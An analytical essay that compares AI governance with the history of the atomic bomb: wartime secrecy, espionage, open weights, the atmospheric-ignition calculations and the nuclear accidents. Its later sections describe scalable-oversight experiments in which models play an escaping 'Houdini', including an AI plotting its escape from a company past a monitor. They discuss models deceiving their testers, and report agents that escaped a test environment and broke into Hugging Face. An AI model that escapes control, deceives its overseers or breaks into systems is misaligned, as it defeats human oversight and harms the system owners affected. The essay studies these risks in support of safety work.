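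In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. Germany relied on heavy water instead and never had enough. Weart thought that if Fermi had published his figure, it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Leopold Aschenbrenner went further in *Situational Awareness*, claiming that Fermi's silence helped to doom the German bomb project. He used the story to argue that AI companies must guard their algorithmic secrets, the methods that let them train better models with less computing power.

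This is probably wrong. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) recalculates both sides' results with modern data. Physicists measure absorption in millibarns, a unit for the size of the target each nucleus presents to a neutron. The corrected figures are 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for the graphite Bothe tested, which was the purest that German industry made in quantity.

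Most of the difference came from traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers could use an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Siemens had lost its supply of American coke in January 1940. Bothe burned some of his graphite and tested the ash for impurities, but boron escapes during burning, by a process that chemists did not fully understand until the 1950s. He therefore blamed the carbon. Park and his co-authors conclude that he was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical.

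Fermi's figure would still have told the Germans that purer graphite was worth looking for. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small amount of it in 1940. But the Germans had other chances to learn this. Wilhelm Hanle, at Göttingen, detected the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment, though Bothe apparently never learned of his results directly. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Soviet physicists published graphite's properties as a moderator in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but seemingly no one in Germany noticed. Rhodes has repeated the older story of a simple German mistake, so many of his readers in AI probably believe it.

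### What the secrecy achieved

In a 2015 case study, Katja Grace examined whether Szilard had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger, and what this might teach people worried about AI. She used primary and secondary sources and two interviews. Her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarised her conclusions in *New report* (2015) and warned that nobody had separately vetted them. She found that Szilard's secret patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, but his campaign against publication kept many sensitive results out of print and encouraged others to do the same. She thought his efforts had probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events could have gone. They may have made little difference in the end, because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

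Grace's distinction is fair to Szilard, who could not know in 1940 that Germany would give up. A precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary. It is also hard to tell from the outcome whether the precaution worked. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that secrecy kept it from learning about the project.

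Withholding Turner's paper on plutonium is more likely to have succeeded than withholding Fermi's figure for graphite. But according to Ord, German scientists had the same idea by July 1940, about two months after Turner. The Soviets learned of it only in 1943, from spies. If withholding the paper delayed anyone by years, it was probably the Soviet Union, which was not Szilard's main worry. American physicists discovered plutonium itself in December 1940, and Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that the details were not published until after the war.

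The campaign's most lasting effect was on institutions. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein told Grace that it had only modest success at first but gave physicists their first serious system for reviewing papers on security grounds. Control of the system passed to civilian officials and then, by 1943, to the Army. The people who set it up thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of the secrecy to end soon after the war, but much of it never ended.

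The halt in publication was also a clue that secret work was under way. Early in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgi Flerov, then an air force lieutenant, searched American journals in a university library for reactions to his own work on fission. He found none, and the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject altogether. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin that April. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, which seems too early for Flerov. It is unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered, because Soviet intelligence already had a summary of Britain's secret report on the bomb.

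American officials repeated the mistake after Hiroshima. The government's public history of the project mentioned, in one sentence, that a by-product of fission can stop a reactor. Officials had meant to keep this secret, so they cut the sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned which problem to take seriously. By contrast, AI companies now withhold so much that an outsider learns little from what any one of them leaves out.

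### Soviet spies and a company's lead

The Manhattan Project had much stricter security than Breit's committee. General Groves put the main laboratory in the desert, had its mail censored and allowed most workers to know only what they needed for their own jobs. Spies nevertheless obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb, according to a later Soviet estimate cited by Ord. John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow the summary of the British report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists first saw its findings. In 1943 the Soviets learned that reactors could run on natural uranium. By October 1945 Klaus Fuchs had given them a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb. Most of the spies acted out of conviction, and offers of money disgusted some of them. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

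Ord used the example of Los Alamos to argue against some people's suggestion that a developer could build powerful AI first and use its lead over rivals to work on safety just before the AI became dangerous. He argued that even with security as good as that of Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The developer would then have almost no time to spare, so safety research has to go on alongside the rest of AI development.

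He raised the main objection himself, that only the Soviet Union spied so well, helped by an unusual network and widespread sympathy for communism. He suggested that a belief in open technology might similarly help spies in future. Money can also motivate spying. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI hardware while secretly working for Chinese firms.

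The Soviet case alone does not show that a developer whose ideas leak will lose its lead. The Soviets had Klaus Fuchs's description of the bomb in 1945 but still needed almost four years to test one, because they had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. The United States kept a substantial lead even though its ideas leaked quickly.

Ord's conclusion may fit AI better than it fits the bomb, because a rival that already has chips and data centres can try out a leaked idea almost at once. *AI researchers' challenges*, an Interconnects commentary prompted by the film *Oppenheimer*, reports an estimate that most such ideas took zero to 18 months to get from closed laboratories to open developers. The estimate is close to Ord's range, but it was an informal guess about a few techniques.

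A rival may not need a leak, because using or selling a technology shows that it is feasible. Ord considers the feasibility of the bomb one of the most important secrets, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The release showed that the approach worked, although OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a comparable model, with its weights.

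Some safety research may have to come late because it needs the most capable models. Amodei made this argument when he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have been of little use. A company that has to wait for those models needs extra time at the end and cannot count on secrecy to provide it. It would have to get that time from more computing power or an agreement with its rivals.

### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

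In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to withhold a language model. GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already released their own copy of the full model in August.

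GPT-2 was harmless by present standards, and its staged release is mainly of interest as a precedent. OpenAI's announcement cited debates about publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, not nuclear physics. But like Szilard's 1939 plan, the staged release was a compromise between publishing everything and keeping silent. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) pointed out that researchers already chose among many degrees of openness, and called for more experiments with them.

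Publication then declined, largely for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the growing secrecy about algorithms to commercial interests. Companies also solved the problem that Szilard had raised with the uranium committee by paying young researchers very well for work they are not allowed to publish.

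The atomic bomb played only a minor part in decisions about publishing AI research. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. A blog essay by Scott Alexander, which begins with the atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel, had prompted the exchange. Sutskever could have reached his view without the Wells example, since his own reason was that an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might use OpenAI's published work to build an unsafe AI.

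Companies now guard their model weights most closely. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter security, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits work because the files are large. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a thief who can send out only one megabyte a second needs 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. Ideas take up much less data, so the limits protect them less. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that protecting algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protecting weights, and suggests studying how the Manhattan Project kept its information secure.

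Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in 2026 because of the risk of cyberattacks, but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls the model proof that AI is now of strategic consequence to nations, and wants the law to make companies protect their model weights. But he thinks the best comparison for now is with cars, aircraft or drugs. He expects that the most powerful systems may later look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", but he argues against regulating them as such before then and does not use the comparison to justify restricting Mythos Preview.

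People outside the companies use the precedent more directly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses Szilard's embargo when it considers whether the US government could classify AI research. US law already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes banning research that makes AI more capable. It suggests that governments start by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

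Breit's committee offers some support for this, since it had no legal powers and still succeeded within weeks. But it dealt with a small field whose members were watching Germany defeat France. AI researchers number in the tens of thousands, work for competing companies and countries, and have no common enemy. Many would be in Joliot-Curie's position, asked to withhold their results by people they hardly know while a competitor prepares to publish.

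### Four years and three months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the American Trinity test. The gap in AI looks far smaller. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best closed models available to the public.

These figures measure different things. The four years are how long one government took to repeat a particular achievement, including building the factories. The three months are how far one group of products trails another on a set of tests, while both groups keep improving. A comparison of publicly available models also leaves out models that companies have not released. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, and an open model matches it three months after that, outsiders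 get something similar seven months after the company did.

The three months are more worrying in one respect, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model as soon as it appears, whereas after August 1949 only one more government had the bomb. The closest nuclear equivalent would be the time until anyone could obtain a working bomb, which has not happened in more than 80 years. In AI, the closest equivalent of the Soviet test would be a second developer matching a specific dangerous ability, such as Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers. A general benchmark score is only a rough guide to when that happens.

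The American lead on the hydrogen bomb was either one year or three, depending on the milestone chosen. The United States first tested one in 1952. Ord's table gives 1953 for the Soviet Union, but he notes that most of that explosion's power came from fission and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb came in 1955.

### The case for openness

Bohr thought science had to be open and stand above national disputes, and he saw secrecy as a serious threat to this. In June 1950 he published an open letter to the United Nations calling for an "open world", in which countries would give one another full access to information. He argued that countries could never trust an agreement to control nuclear weapons while each suspected the others of hiding something. The Korean War began about two weeks later, and the letter had almost no effect.

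Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, made a more practical case to President Truman in September 1945, which Wellerstein quoted to Grace. Bush argued that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. If each side tried to keep its science secret, he thought, Russian spies would learn a good deal about American work, while the United States would learn little about Russia's. He did not propose sharing the details of the bomb's construction or the manufacturing processes, which he thought were the real secret.

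Secrecy can also harm the people who keep it. Hatz cites an argument by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe that secrecy can seriously damage an organisation's deliberations and undermine the trust that cooperation depends on. The bomb's history has examples on both sides of the war. Bothe did not learn of Hanle's discovery of the boron, and most scientists at Los Alamos never saw the reports that Germany had no bomb.

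Today's advocates of open models put more weight on inspection and competition. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, signed by 235 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that closed models can also fail or be compromised without outsiders being able to tell, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. Open weights, they said, let many researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards. They also defended distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation but denied ever having sought a ban on open weights.

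Letting outsiders inspect a model's weights is a good reason to publish them if the model could do little harm. If the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the benefit of inspection has to outweigh the risk of releasing weights that nobody can recall. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user.

Bohr's example gives open weights less support than it may seem to. He wanted nations to share knowledge so that they could jointly control dangerous materials such as plutonium, and he did not propose distributing the materials themselves. His argument applies more naturally to openness about what models can do and what their developers plan. The outside evaluators Amodei wants inside every frontier company would be a step toward that openness if they could publish their findings, and the companies could still keep the weights private.

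## Calculating the chance of catastrophe and learning from accidents

In 1942, one of the physicists planning the atomic bomb asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. They had to decide what counted as evidence that it would not, and outside evaluators at an AI company would face a similar question about whether a new model is safe. People now cite the physicists' answer both as an example of how to handle an extreme risk and as a reason to stop worrying about such risks.

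### Igniting the atmosphere

At a small meeting in Berkeley that summer, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make its nitrogen fuse. Nitrogen makes up almost four-fifths of the air, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. They hardly ever do, because their positive charges repel each other, but at a high enough temperature they would collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion. Each fusion might then heat the air around it and cause more, until the reaction had spread around the world. The physicists had a similar worry about hydrogen in the oceans.

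Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer got quite excited and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed with him. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) also dates Oppenheimer's trip to the summer of 1942. Nautilus dates it to July 1943, which would mean that Oppenheimer went to Compton about a year after Bethe had done the calculation.

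Fusion in air, like a fire, spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. In very hot air, nuclei pass energy to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. The physicists therefore had to compare how fast fusion would add energy with how fast radiation would remove it.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made this comparison in a Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three assumed the most dangerous case wherever they were unsure. In their worst case, two nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Each fusion releases 17.7 million electronvolts, a few million times as much as one molecule gives off in an ordinary fire, and all of that energy stays in the heated air.

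The safety factor is the ratio of energy lost to energy produced. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. The factor fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would still lose 60 per cent more energy than it gained. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a bomb heats the air only to a few million degrees.

The heated region also has to be large, or the products of each fusion will fly out of it before they can heat more nitrogen. The report estimates that it would need a radius of nearly 60 metres. Heating that much air to the dangerous temperature would require the complete fission of more than a thousand tons of uranium or plutonium, whereas the Trinity bomb fissioned little more than a kilogram of plutonium. In a region that large, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, a process called Compton scattering.

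LA-602 came out 13 months after the Trinity test, so beforehand the physicists had to rely on Bethe's estimate and Konopinski's earlier work at Los Alamos for reassurance. Bethe told Horgan that ignition never crossed his mind at the test. But James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's overseers, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash lasted much longer than he had expected.

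The 1946 report also ended less confidently than it began. It allowed for a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. That support came after Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure the fusion of nitrogen nuclei, which turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed.

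In 1975 Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, had the problem recalculated by computer. He told a government official in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) that the calculation assumed a 375-megaton explosion and, for most of the reactions, rates ten to a thousand times the measured ones. Fusion in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. In a similar calculation, a sea made entirely of heavy water also failed to burn.

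### Three in a million

The best-known number in the story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In a passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

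Later writers have changed the figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call the story apocryphal and give the figure as three in 100,000, ten times larger than Buck's. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so Horgan's figure implies just under 800 expected deaths, Buck's about 7,000, and the 2025 paper's about 69,000.

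It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, and a safety factor of 1.6 can't be converted into a chance of disaster. Bethe thought that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote in 1976: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

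In his memoir, Compton wrote that he and Oppenheimer agreed the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. This rule is stricter than Buck's number, and it is a better precedent for AI because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to build. But it did not delay anything, since the two men let work on the bomb continue during the calculations and had the answer long before there was a bomb to test.

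### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who campaigns for AI safety, wants AI companies to do something similar. He and three of his students wrote the 2025 paper that gives the figure as three in 100,000. The paper also defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark put this probability at 90 per cent and argued that it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He hoped that if several companies agreed on an estimate, governments would find the political will to set common safety rules.

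The paper is mainly about scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Engels and colleagues modeled this as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to escape it. They made language models play four games against each other. In the first, Houdini hides a flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In the second, two models argue opposite sides of a question and the Guard decides who is right. The third is Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the fourth, an AI at an imaginary company plots its escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates what happens.

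The researchers then plotted each model's skill at a game against its general ability. They measured both with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point lead in a game means the stronger player should win about ten times out of eleven. The ratings for general ability came from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The researchers used the resulting lines to estimate how a Guard would do against a much stronger Houdini.

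A Guard can oversee the strongest model indirectly by checking a model slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Oversight succeeds only if every step does, so the researchers multiplied the chances of success at each step and looked for the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. For a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, they estimated the following.

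| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Escape from a company | 9.4% | 90.6% |

Debate looks by far the safest game, but the overseer barely does better than a judge who picks a side at random, who would be right half the time. Tegmark's 90 per cent is close to the failure rates in the other three games. The paper does not present these rates as the Compton constant. It says that an estimate would need more realistic tests, and it lists the weaknesses of its own tests. The researchers had instructed the models to deceive, the hidden flaws were often obvious to humans, and planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out.

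A usable calculation would need win rates from the work that overseers actually do, against models that had some reason of their own to deceive. It would need to know how far those results hold for models stronger than any in the tests. It would also have to take account of failures that tend to occur together, since two models with similar training may miss the same trick. And it would need to know how often people run the risk. If p is the chance of losing control each time and τ is the time between occasions, the period over which the chance of keeping control falls to a half is

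τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

If a company runs a risk once a year, with a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50 per cent after 6.6 years. With a 1 per cent chance each time, this takes 69 years. Running the risk half as often doubles either figure, so a company could make the world safer without knowing the chance of failure on each occasion.

The calculation also assumes a method of control that companies may not be using, whereas the physicists knew roughly which bomb they were going to explode. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier company using such oversight protocols in production. It reports the same for safety cases for AI control, which are full arguments that a company's safeguards would hold even if the model tried to defeat them.

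### Why physics could settle the question

The physicists of 1942 did not know an important number, but they could set an upper limit on it. Two nuclei must come together to fuse, and the energy they release cannot exceed the energy equivalent of the difference in mass before and after. These limits would hold whatever nitrogen's unknown properties turned out to be.

Physicists could also use stars as evidence, because the laws of nuclear physics are the same there as on Earth. Bethe's March 1946 article, *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?*, compared the material around a bomb with the inside of stars. He argued that nuclear reactions would be less frequent around the bomb than in stars, where even the reaction between hydrogen and carbon would take millions of years to use up the sun's carbon.

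No established theory of AI lets researchers calculate the chance of catastrophe. Scaling laws predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, but not whether it will try to deceive the people who test it. Nobody knows a limit on how persuasive or deceptive an AI could be, and researchers have no existing superintelligence to study first. A straight line through the results for today's models might continue or bend, and there is no deeper principle from which to predict which will happen. Results differ so much across the four oversight games that the answer depends mostly on which game real oversight resembles.

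*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) takes a different view of the missing theory. It compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who also had no large statistical trials to rely on. It argues that the probabilities used in managing risk are often imprecise and contested, and that decision-makers have to work with expert judgement when doing nothing is itself a choice.

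This is a good reason to take a warning seriously, and the *Challenger* engineers were right. It is less useful to a company that wants to prove its product is safe. According to Engels and colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton regards loss of control as the likely outcome, his fellow pioneer Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible, and Dario Amodei puts it at 10 to 20 per cent. Disagreement that wide can justify caution, but no regulator would license a reactor if estimates of its risk were so far apart. The American standard for reactors is less than one chance in 10,000 a year of damage to the core.

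Companies could also choose the tests that gave the lowest number. Tegmark's demand still has some value without a theory, because a company that publishes a calculation has to state its assumptions, and others can attack them. Critics have much less to examine when a chief executive offers only a percentage. Bethe could reassure his colleagues because Teller had done a calculation, in which Bethe found unjustified assumptions.

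### Castle Bravo

Even good physics can give a wrong answer. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A caption in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, and the actual yield as 15 megatons. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8 megatons.

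The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that when lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the more common lithium-7 to contribute almost nothing, but the explosion's fast neutrons broke it up as well, which made more tritium and released more neutrons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

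The designers of Castle Bravo came from Los Alamos, which had also produced LA-602, the reassuring calculation about igniting the atmosphere. They wanted the most accurate prediction of the bomb's yield they could get, but their prediction was far too low because they had omitted a reaction. LA-602 instead calculated an upper limit by deliberately exaggerating the reactions it considered, so a forgotten reaction would have mattered only if it was stronger than those exaggerations.

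LA-602 did leave out one reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled its concentration in the atmosphere. This reaction could not ignite the atmosphere, but the physicists had missed a worldwide effect of their bombs on the nitrogen they were studying.

A company that wants to show its AI is safe should therefore try to calculate an upper bound, as LA-602 did, rather than a best guess. For example, it could assume that a model will try to deceive its testers at every opportunity and ask whether the safeguards would still hold, which is the idea behind AI control. But the company still has to guess how good the model is at deception, and it has no equivalent of the physical limit that nuclei must touch to react.

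### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo to illustrate a general problem with very small probabilities. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a billion is giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The chance of a mistake may be far greater than one in a billion. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

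P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the calculated risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, the chance of a serious error in the calculation is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if there is an error is 1 per cent. The possibility of error then adds 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the calculated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

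An error rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that, with thorough scrutiny, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers. Their best example is a 1999 calculation by physicists that a particle collider at Brookhaven, New York, had less than two chances in a billion a year of destroying the earth. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

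The physicists' safety argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the earth. But even if such collisions destroyed most planets, any observers would be on a planet that had survived, so the earth's survival is weak evidence that the collisions are safe. Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found this problem in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. They corrected the argument and still found that the risk was tiny.

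The formula also helps explain the dispute between Buck and Bethe. When Bethe called ignition impossible, he was setting P(X given A), the chance of ignition if the argument was sound, to zero. A physicist in 1945 could have agreed and still allowed one chance in 1,000 that the argument was wrong, and one in 1,000 that the air would burn if it was. Multiplying the two gives one in a million, which is close to Buck's figure, so a number like his could have arisen without anyone calculating a probability from the physics.

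Nobody has reason to use such numbers for atmospheric ignition now. Ord and colleagues explain that independent arguments reduce the risk from error, because all of them would have to fail together. The case against ignition rests on the energy balance, the comparison with stars, the later measurements, the Livermore calculation and the Soviet test of a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, which did not ignite the atmosphere.

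The chance of an error in such a calculation is much harder to keep small for AI. Suppose a company calculates that a model has a one in a million chance of escaping its control, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the argument behind this figure is unsound, and a 5 per cent chance of escape if it is. The total risk is about 1 per cent. Lowering the calculated figure to one in a billion would hardly change the total. The company would do better to find a second argument that does not depend on the first.

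The same reasoning lowers very high estimates. If there is an even chance that the argument behind Tegmark's 90 per cent is flawed, and the risk would be 10 per cent if it were, the total risk is 50 per cent, which is still appalling. The formula therefore matters much more to someone who says AI is almost certainly safe than to someone who says it is very dangerous.

A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since any argument might be wrong. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody has suggested how that could destroy the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. People have suggested several ways a superintelligent AI could cause a disaster, and it is harder to think of ways that not building it would cause one as large. Supporters of the race argument, however, claim that not building it could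 cause such a disaster by letting a rival win.

### Demanding calculation and dismissing fear

Tegmark makes the companies responsible for calculating the risk, but others use the same story to place that responsibility on people who warn about AI. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* praises the physicists for taking the danger seriously and doing the physics. It asks for the same discipline from Amodei, calling his warning about a swarm of AI agents an extraordinary claim. It also argues that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction, so people should judge how likely a disaster is separately from how bad it would be.

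It is fair to ask Amodei for evidence that outsiders can examine, but the precedent only partly supports the article. Teller only had to show a real possibility that the air would burn, and the project then had to show that it would not. If the physicists had applied the article's title to Teller's suggestion, they could have ignored it, since the claim was extraordinary and he had no measurements.

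Some people use the story more crudely, to dismiss fears about AI altogether. Mint reports that opponents of federal regulation cite the worry that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and say that AI is now going through the same stage of "exotic fears" as every technological breakthrough. The column replies that only a few Manhattan Project scientists had this fear and that calculations overcame it, whereas all of AI's inventors and leaders admit that AI may bring physical disaster. LeCun's estimate shows that "all" is an exaggeration.

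A better reply is that the fear of igniting the air went away because Bethe and Konopinski had a good argument against it, not because it was exotic. Anyone who wants to dismiss fears of AI in the same way needs an argument as good. One false alarm is also weak evidence about the next. Physicists correctly predicted that the air would not burn, but they underestimated Castle Bravo's yield by a factor of two and a half. Someone could cite whichever case supports the policy they already prefer.

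There is also a selection effect like the one Tegmark and Bostrom noticed. If a bomb had set fire to the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to write about it. Our history can only contain cases where the feared catastrophe didn't happen, so a list of such false alarms would look reassuring whatever the true risks had been.

In early 1946, as the Navy was preparing to explode a bomb under water, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Harvard, wrote to Bethe that the argument for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe would appear "exceedingly weak" to outsiders. He feared the explosion less than the public's reaction if people later learned that scientists had been careless. Although AI companies have warned the public more than the physicists did, they have hardly asked for its consent any more often.

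### Deaths at Los Alamos

A risk estimate is easier to test if it also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking those predictions against what happens. No one could learn from an accident that ended the world, but the Manhattan Project had many smaller accidents to learn from.

Two of the worst accidents involved the same ball of plutonium, a little smaller than a critical mass. On 21 August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a 24-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, was stacking bricks of tungsten carbide around it. The bricks reflected escaping neutrons back into the plutonium, which brought it closer to a chain reaction. He was working alone at night, against the rules, with only a guard in the room. His instruments showed that one more brick would be too many, and as he pulled the brick back, he dropped it onto the pile. He knocked it away, but the burst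 of radiation killed him 25 days later.

The laboratory reviewed its procedures and required at least two people for such experiments, at least two neutron monitors with audible alarms, and a written plan that covered possible accidents. It also began to discuss remotely operated equipment.

These changes did not prevent Louis Slotin's death. On 21 May 1946 he was showing colleagues how to bring the same plutonium close to a chain reaction by lowering a hollow half-sphere of beryllium over it. He had removed the spacers meant to keep the beryllium from closing completely and was holding it open with a screwdriver blade. When the screwdriver slipped, Slotin flipped the beryllium off with his hand, but he died nine days later. The seven other people in the room survived.

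After Slotin's death, Los Alamos stopped assembling near-critical material by hand. Its scientists built machines to do the work and ran them from about a quarter of a mile away, so that a slip would no longer kill anyone. The rules introduced after Daghlian's death had relied on people being more careful near the plutonium. Physicists at the laboratory already understood the danger before either accident, and Slotin had sat in hospital with Daghlian, who was his friend.

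### Chernobyl and the term "safety culture"

The term "safety culture" came from nuclear power, not from Los Alamos. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a safety test for which the operators had switched off several protective systems. Later that year, a group advising the International Atomic Energy Agency used the term in its report on the accident. In 1991 the group defined it, roughly, as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that make safety an overriding priority.

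The 1986 report put most of the blame on the operators, largely because Soviet officials had done so. In 1992 the group revised its account and gave more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods could briefly increase the power at the bottom of the reactor, so pressing the emergency shutdown button could make things worse. Soviet engineers had noticed this effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it, and the operators' instructions did not properly warn of it. The group now found a poor safety culture among designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

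The revision is a useful warning about how people use the term "safety culture". An AI company may have employees who worry, read history and speak freely at meetings, and still rely on a shutdown mechanism that nobody has tested under the conditions it is meant for. Chernobyl's operators broke rules, but even if they had followed them, they would still have had a dangerous reactor and a misleading manual.

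### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. In his September essay, Amodei gave this incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Like the accidents at Los Alamos, it happened during a test meant to study something dangerous.

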